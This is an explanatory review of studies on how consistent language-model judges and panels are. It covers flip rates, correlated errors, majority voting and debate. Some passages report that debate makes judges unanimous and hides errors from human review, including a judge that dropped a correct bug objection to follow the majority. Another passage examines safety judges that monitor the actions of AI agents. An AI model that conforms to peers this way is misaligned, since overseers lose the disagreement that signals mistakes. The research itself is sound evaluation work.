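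Majority voting can make the effect of changing a prompt more visible. Suppose a new prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.4. Two single answers, one from each prompt, will differ 52% of the time, barely more than the 48% for two answers to the first prompt. If each prompt is instead put to a majority vote of 101 answers, the two results will differ 96% of the time, compared with 4% for two such votes on the first prompt. Voting removes almost all the random variation, so a moderate shift in the model's probabilities almost always changes the majority answer.

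Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test with five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using one fixed prompt and four batches of 32 samples per question. They estimated how often a model gave each answer to a question, simulated independent draws with those probabilities, and measured how strongly the samples agreed when the winning answer was wrong. For these models, the simulation reproduced all the agreement in the real batches, but for the GPT-4.1 models it reproduced only 59–93%. Either the different prompts or the different models could explain this gap, because no model appeared in both sets of data.

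### Moral dilemmas told in different ways

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered the question deliberately. They collected 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or say that it needed more information. These questions have no agreed right answer, so the study measures only stability.

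The four models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, which are all several generations old by now. Each judged the original dilemma three times, and its commonest verdict became the reference. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote 11 altered versions of each dilemma:

- Three had surface edits, such as a different location or one irrelevant extra sentence.
- Two changed the point of view. One kept the first person but removed the forum's style and jargon, and the other retold the story in the third person.
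- Six added a short persuasive cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered versions and agreed that all kept the original conflict. The four models gave about 129,000 verdicts on the altered versions. The table shows how often these differed from the reference verdict. The last column gives the share of dilemmas on which the three verdicts on the original text were not all the same.

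| Model | Surface edit | Point of view | Persuasive cue | Three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits flipped verdicts about as often as random variation would. The comparison is not quite like for like, however, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from their majority. If a model gives the rarer of two verdicts 10% of the time, three runs disagree on 27% of occasions, but a fourth run differs from their majority on only 12%. On dilemmas with two plausible verdicts, repeating the original text would flip between a third and two thirds of the share in the last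 column, or roughly 3–6% overall. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Third-person versions flipped 27.3% of verdicts and first-person versions 21.3%. Some of this may come from losing the forum's wording and from instructions that matched the new format, since instructions alone could flip a verdict. On 100 unaltered dilemmas, making the models explain themselves before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which sets up the model's task, changed 22.5%. Four models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts between set-ups.

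Variation in a model's repeated answers to the original dilemma partly predicted these flips. The researchers took 15 verdicts from each model on 200 dilemmas and measured their spread with a form of entropy that is 0 when all the verdicts are the same and 1 when all five possible verdicts are equally common. To avoid using the same verdict in both measures, they calculated the spread from 14 verdicts and counted flips against the remaining one. The correlation between spread and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, lower than the 0.37 to 0.71 in the paper's abstract. The predicted chance of a flip was 15–25% when the spread was about 0.05, close to unanimous, and 35–55% when it was 0.4, roughly a 10–5 split.

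A close vote among repeated answers is a useful but weak sign that a change in the question's wording will flip the verdict. Even a near-unanimous vote left a substantial risk of a flip, because repeating a question samples only the randomness in the model's answers to that wording and doesn't show how much a different wording would shift the distribution of its answers.

The most fragile verdict was that no one was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give its flip rate as 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in others, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models first blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him.

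### A judge that changes its verdict

Engineers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. Many set the temperature to zero and assume this makes its verdicts repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by sending judges the same comparisons ten times. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 5% of verdicts flipped between runs. The rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that these were about one comparison in eight. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but suspects the servers, where rounding errors can depend on which other requests the hardware is also processing.

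Stability differed widely between judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. The flips mostly cancelled out when Gemini's verdicts were combined into a ranking of ten models. Every run produced the same set of top models, whichever cutoff Ayyagari used, and only some neighbours in the middle of the ranking swapped places.

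The flip rate is higher when the two answers are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 such pairs and had two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. Most pairs were much more stable than this, but on 28% of the pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. Matching the majority of all 50 votes with 95% probability took 11 votes on average, and 15 for the least stable pairs. The prompts weren't identical, because Yagubyan put the two answers in a random order each time. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose whichever answer came first.

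More recent judges still change some verdicts when asked the same question again. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent 439 comparisons twice to each of five judges in October 2026. The share of verdicts repeated was 98.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 97.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 91.1% for Qwen3.8-27B and 90.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. On a second set, where one answer was clearer than the other, each judge repeated at least 97% of its verdicts.

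The same paper examines typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, so researchers can measure how sure a model is without asking it repeatedly. Lukassen and colleagues defined the margin as the distance between the model's probability and 0.5, rather than as a number of votes. They then altered the prompts in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the two answers or adding a claim that most people preferred one of them.

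Each additional 0.1 of margin roughly halved the odds of a flip (odds ratio 0.47). If 30% of verdicts flip when the model's probability for its chosen answer is 0.55, this ratio implies that about 17% flip at 0.65, 9% at 0.75, 4% at 0.85 and 2% at 0.95. In the raw figures from nine of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for difficult questions. When the options of multiple-choice questions were reordered, the typed decision model Jev changed about 30% of its choices on easy questions and about 60% on hard ones.

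In two other tests, even confident verdicts often flipped. One test rewrote either the better or the worse answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful. When the better answer was rewritten, the typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The other test added an invented citation to the better answer, and the models tended to judge that answer less favorably. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, so asking them again would have produced an almost unanimous vote without revealing that these changes could flip the verdict.

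## Panels of different language models acting as judges

When one language model judges an answer repeatedly, every vote carries that model's biases. An engineer can instead take a majority vote among models from different companies. Such a panel should come closer to the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes if its models make different mistakes, but in practice they share many mistakes.

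### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if the sentences are "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A man is performing for a crowd", some people will say that the second follows, and others will say that it does neither because the first doesn't mention a crowd. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as the right answer. In the first dataset, MNLI, at least 80 of the 100 people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items.

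For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, then measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated. If k judges have an average correlation of r, their effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On MNLI, the correlation between the judges' errors, r, was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. In general, k judges have k / (1 + (k − 1)r) effective votes, which is k if r is 0 and one if r is 1. The formula comes from the variance of an average, since averaging k errors divides the variance by k if they are independent, but only by the effective number if they are correlated. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, so adding equally correlated judges would never make the panel equivalent to three independent ones.

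An effective number far below k doesn't prove that the judges share a defect, because judges also tend to err together when some items are harder than others. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten of each item's hundred human labels at random. These simulated people vote independently on any given item, yet the panels had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The language models' lower numbers suggest that they share errors beyond those that come from items people find hard.

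The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, the best judge on 71.8% and the majority vote on 72.0%. Kohli estimated that the vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had kept the same error rates but voted independently. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or about 14% when Kohli sorted the items into finer groups. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, but an item can be easy for people and hard for language models, so these percentages may be too low.

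Kohli reports accuracy by the entropy of the votes, which corresponds to the splits in this table. The last column comes from the simulation of independent judges.

| Vote | Items | Majority right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

On the remaining 111 items, all three answers received votes. The majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the non-unanimous ones. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a 5–4 vote is as reliable as a single judge, but here it was about 20 percentage points less reliable than the average judge. The judges' average accuracy evidently didn't apply to the items that divided them.

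Some of these errors are debatable. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. On 22 of those items, fewer than half the people had chosen the answer counted as correct.

### Why better weighting barely helped

Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the MNLI score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' individual accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%. If each vote counts in proportion to the judge's accuracy, the four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the five worst have 3.30, so the four best would still lose a 5–4 vote. Weights this similar can change the answer only when the unweighted count is tied, which happened on 11 items.

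Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. It lowered accuracy to 70.7%, probably because it infers reliability from agreement and so gives too much weight to judges that repeat one another's mistakes. Another method gave less weight to judges with correlated errors. It raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points on three tasks but lowered it by 2.5 points on a fourth, and no choice of weights can help when every judge is wrong.

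The other tasks gave similar results. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the likelier of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

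The comparison slightly favours the best single judge over the panel, because Kohli identified that judge from the same items. An engineer would need labelled examples to find the best judge in advance, and the best judge varied by task.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation, which averaged 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, but asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

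### Larger panels

Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the measurement with 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* They found 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli found with nine judges. If the judges' errors had the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli found on MNLI, 32 judges would have had 2.44 effective votes. The average correlation in the larger panel must therefore have been higher, between 0.43 and 0.49 depending on the dataset.

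Li and colleagues also asked how many randomly chosen people would estimate the split in human opinion as accurately as the panel does. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. Estimating those shares from one random person's answer gives an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54, and using m people gives 0.54/m. A panel that votes unanimously for the most common label has an error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. It therefore estimates the split about as well as two people (0.54/0.26), even though its answer counts as right. By this measure, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these values only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

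Choosing a panel's members carefully helped a little. Li and colleagues compared every possible panel of five and of seven judges. The panel made up of the most accurate individual judges was never the best, because strong models tended to make the same mistakes. Replacing one or two of them with models ranked 15th or lower raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The smallest gain is one item in 1,000, and the researchers used the same items to choose the panels and to measure their accuracy, so some of the improvement may be luck.

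Similar problems arise when models answer questions instead of judging answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

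Whether majority voting helps depends on the alternative, though Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. The average model scored 0.746, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would do much better to take a vote than to pick a model at random, but someone who does know should use that model. Manrique and colleagues also conclude that no other unsupervised rule could do better, which goes beyond their evidence because they tested only majority voting.

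Voting can also have little effect when the judges are about equally accurate. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models decide whether solutions were correct, given the reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and juries of three drawn from the five best judges added only 0.06 percentage points.

### Close votes on computer code

Close votes can show where a panel needs help even when the panel is mediocre overall. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge 3,241 short programs without running them. Seven other models had written the programs, and about 80% passed the full set of tests used to determine correctness.

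| Vote | Programs | Verdicts that were wrong | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 525 | 37.9% | 33.7% | 53.6% |
| 5–2 or wider | 2,716 | 13.6% | 7.5% | 39.1% |

Verdicts were almost three times as likely to be wrong on a 4–3 vote as on a wider one, but the wider votes still accounted for 370 of the 569 errors because they were much more common. The percentages imply that about 140 of the 199 errors on 4–3 votes were rejections of correct programs. On wider votes, slightly more than half of the errors were acceptances of faulty programs.

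In one case, a program had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. For n of at least 2, 10ⁿ⁻¹ start with 1, 9 × 10ⁿ⁻² end with 1, and 10ⁿ⁻² do both, so the total is 18 × 10ⁿ⁻². The program used this formula, but the judges voted 4–3 against it, and one of the four gave a mistaken derivation.

Part of the tendency to reject comes from the choice of judges. The strictest judge rejected 52.6% of the programs and the most lenient 10.5%, while only about 20% were faulty. Four of the seven judges rejected at least 29%, so these four could form a majority by themselves. Shu found that the stricter judges were also worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, but cautions that seven judges are too few to establish the cause.

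### Where an extra check pays

Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the first 20% of the tests. This could change the verdict only on a 4–3 vote. On those votes, the check was right 81.7% of the time and the panel 62.1%, so letting the check decide raised accuracy by 19.6 percentage points. Replacing a randomly chosen judge raised it by four sevenths as much, or 11.2 points, because only the four judges in the majority could change the verdict by switching sides.

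| Rule | Programs checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | none | 82.4% |
| Accept every program with a 4–3 vote | none | about 85% |
| Check replaces a random judge on 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 84.3% |
| Check decides 4–3 votes | 16.2% | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | none | 87.2% |
| Check alone | all | 87.6% |

The second row is derived from the error rates and was not one of Shu's tests. About 79% of the programs with 4–3 votes were correct, so accepting all of them would have been right more often than following the panel. Most of the check's benefit therefore came from overruling the panel's rejections of correct programs. The check can't wrongly reject a program, because any program that passes all the tests also passes the first 20%. On 4–3 votes it caught only about 15 of roughly 110 faulty programs. A check that sometimes rejects correct code, as a human reviewer might, could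 help less.

Limiting the check to close votes saved little time, because running the tests took 49 milliseconds while a judge took almost six seconds. The best policy was to check every program and do without the panel. If a check is slow or expensive and an organisation has to keep its panel, a check that can replace only one vote is best used on close votes. A check that can overrule the whole panel could also correct some errors on wider votes.

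The effective number of votes doesn't show this benefit. It was 2.61 before Shu added the check's vote and 2.57 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The number averages over all programs, and the check changed verdicts only on some of the 16% of programs with 4–3 votes.

### How debate removes close votes

Engineers sometimes show the judges one another's arguments and have them vote again, hoping the judges will correct their mistakes. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tested this with seven judges and 600 programs. The judges first voted separately, and the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 programs with a 4–3 vote and 85.5% of the others. Each judge then received the other six verdicts, with a short extract of the reasoning behind each, and voted again.

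One round of debate removed nearly all the disagreement. These are the results for the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round:

| Round | Unanimous | 4–3 votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 39.5% | 10 | 91.8% |
| After one round | 95.2% | 2 | 92.4% |
| After two rounds | 98.6% | 0 | 92.4% |
| After three rounds | 99.3% | 0 | 92.4% |

The debate corrected two of the majority's 24 errors and created none. Only eight of the 24 errors were unanimous at first, but all 22 that remained were unanimous by the third round. A system that sends split votes to a person for review would have flagged 16 errors before the debate and none afterwards. Replacing one judge with a partial test run, as in the earlier study, corrected the majority's verdict on two programs before the debate and none after it.

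The loss was smaller than these numbers suggest, because the splits had not been very informative for these programs. The majority was wrong on 9% of the split votes (16 of 176) and 7% of the unanimous ones (8 of 115). The comparison left out many of the more informative disagreements. After the first round, Shu had to discard 277 programs because at least one judge's verdict was unreadable, and 31% of these had begun with a 4–3 vote, compared with 4% of the programs that remained. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of these cases, but unanimity rose just as sharply when Shu repeated the analysis without that judge.

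Most of the agreement did not depend on persuasion. Shu ran the second vote four ways on the same 280 programs, starting from first votes that were unanimous for 43.2% of them.

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous |
|---|---|
| A request to look again, with no other verdicts | 83.6% |
| Invented verdicts, chosen at random | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
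| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Having judges reconsider without seeing other verdicts produced about four fifths of the increase in agreement. Seeing other verdicts mainly affected which way judges changed their own. In the real debate, 96% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had seen, compared with 90% when the verdicts shown were randomly invented. In one exchange, a judge that had found a real bug dropped its objection because most of the others had called the program correct.

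The second vote may still have improved individual judges. If nearly every judge then agrees with a majority that is right 92% of the time, the weaker judges must have become more accurate. But the panel's accuracy barely improved, and Laddha and colleagues found that debate lowered accuracy in every arrangement of small judges they tested. An engineer who uses close votes to decide what to check should record the first votes and run any checks before asking the judges to vote again.

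### Whether close votes also flip more often

The evidence so far shows that close votes are more often wrong, but not whether they also flip more often. Kohli reran the panel with reworded instructions, but compared overall accuracy rather than individual votes. In a small test within a study of pivotal votes, Shu sent a judge the same request five times for each of 15 cases, all from 4–3 votes. The judge gave at least one different verdict in three of them. Shu did not run a matching test on wide votes.

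Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how rewording a safety policy affects judges, though they tested the judges one at a time. Each judge read the policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then called the actions safe or unsafe. Three people confirmed that the rewording had not changed the policy's meaning. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, not counting the share expected to flip when a judge is given the same input twice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and larger judge, the rewording flipped no more verdicts than repeating the same input did.

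Weng and colleagues counted a case as ambiguous if people gave it different labels under a strict and a lenient standard. For two of the three judges with comparable figures, the excess was only slightly lower on clear cases than on clear and ambiguous cases together, and for the third it was about the same. This kind of ambiguity was therefore a poor guide to which verdicts would flip after rewording. These figures don't show whether a close vote among judges would be a better guide.

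If the judges' flips were independent, close votes would flip far more often than unanimous ones. For example, if each of three judges flips on 10% of items when someone rewords the policy, the same arithmetic as for the nine classifiers shows that a 3–0 vote would flip 2.8% of the time and a 2–1 vote 17.2%.

We can also bound these rates without assuming independence. A 3–0 vote flips only if at least two judges flip together, so its flip rate is at most the sum of the three pairs' rates of flipping together. If flips are independent, each pair flips together on 1% of items, so the total is at most 3%. A 2–1 vote flips only if at least one of the two majority judges flips. Each flips on 10% of items, so the vote's flip rate is at most 20%, however their flips are correlated.

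Weng and colleagues found that different judges mostly flipped on different items. They measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of items on which both flipped by the number on which either did, and it was below 0.20 for every pair. They call this close to zero, but flips with an overlap near 0.20 could still be substantially correlated. If two judges each flip on 10% of items, independence predicts an overlap of 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. An overlap of 0.20 would mean that both flip on 3.3% of items, more than three times the 1% expected under independence. The upper limit on how often a 3–0 vote reverses would then rise from 3% to 10%. Two pairs of judges had overlaps below 0.05, so their flips may have been close to independent.

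### A spread of scores is different from a close vote

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that disagreement reveals fragile results. Four models refereed 378 player actions in nine scripted games. Each estimated an action's chance of success, and the median estimate set the target for a 20-sided die roll. Epstein expected rulings to be less stable when the highest and lowest estimates were far apart, but the correlation between this spread and flipped rulings was only 0.02.

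| Gap between highest and lowest estimate | Rulings | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook's |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.15 | 44 | 9.1% |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | 248 | 10.9% |
| Over 0.35 | 86 | 10.5% |

Epstein counted a flip when the panel and the game's rulebook gave different outcomes for the same action and die roll. The study never changed the players' actions or had the panel rule twice, so it didn't test what happens when the input changes. The result shows only that the spread didn't predict disagreement with the rulebook.

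A spread of estimates also measures something different from a vote margin. Suppose that, with a certain die roll, an action succeeds if the median estimate is at least 0.50. Here are two possible panels:

| Four estimates | Median | Spread | On each side of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.60, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 4–0 |
| 0.48, 0.49, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.505 | 0.05 | 2–2 |

The first panel's estimates are far apart, but all four are high enough for the action to succeed, and the median is well above the cut. The second panel's estimates are nearly identical, but lowering each by 0.01 would reverse the outcome. The spread doesn't depend on where the cut lies, while the vote margin depends on how many judges fall on each side of it. Neither measures the distance from the median to the cut, which is how far the estimates would have to shift together to reverse the result. Epstein's correlation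 is therefore a reason to doubt the spread as a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether close votes flip more often.

The judges' stated confidence was not a useful warning either. Epstein let each judge answer "not sure" and counted any confidence below 0.4 as an abstention, but no judge's confidence fell below 0.56 in 1,511 individual rulings.

The panel and the rulebook gave different outcomes for 40 actions, but the total number of successes rose by only eight because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 of the 378 rulings, and it changed in at least one game each of the four times Epstein reran a single judge. Another finding depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one of the four reruns.

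### How often a good panel looks divided

People who see a divided panel may assume that something has gone wrong, but even ideal judges often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues use "visible dissent" for a vote with at least two members on each side. They leave out lone dissenters because a single mistake can explain those. For K independent judges who are each right with probability p, and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the chance of visible dissent is

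1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p).

The two terms after the 1 are the chances that at most one judge is right and that at most one is wrong. The table gives results for two levels of accuracy.

| Judges | Visible dissent, p = 0.7 | Majority right, p = 0.7 | Visible dissent, p = 0.9 | Majority right, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.1% | 83.7% | 8.1% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 80.4% | 90.1% | 22.5% | 99.9% |
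| 15 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 45.1% | 99.997% |
| 25 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 72.9% | over 99.999% |

As the panel grows, both visible dissent and a correct majority become almost certain. The correct majority approaches certainty faster than dissent does when each judge's accuracy, p, is above 0.8, and more slowly when it is below. The chance of a wrong majority falls at about the same rate as the chance of an even split. There are roughly 2ᴷ ways to split K votes evenly, each with probability (pq)ᴷᐟ², where q = 1 − p, so this chance shrinks by a factor of about 2√(pq) with each extra judge. The chance that nearly all the judges are right shrinks by a factor of about p. The two factors are equal when 4pq = p², which gives p = 4q, or p = 0.8.

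If p is below 0.8, visible dissent becomes more common than a correct majority as judges are added. This first happens with six judges at p = 0.6, 14 at p = 0.7 and 32 at p = 0.75. It never happens when p is 0.8 or above. A panel can be both divided and right, so reaching this point doesn't mean it has failed. Sasahara and colleagues leave the question of how users would react to such panels to future experiments.

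A split vote alone therefore doesn't show that a panel is unreliable, but a margin much narrower than expected from the judges' accuracy suggests that the item is unusually hard.

Panels of language models can agree more often than independent judges would. The nine judges in Kohli's MNLI test were right 67.5% of the time on average. Nine independent judges with that accuracy would be unanimous on about 3% of items, but Kohli's were unanimous on 32%. At least two judges disagreed with the leading answer on about 50% of items, compared with 84% for independent judges. Easy items can also increase agreement, so shared mistakes don't explain all of the difference. But 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas Kohli's calculation for independent judges gives about 0.02%.
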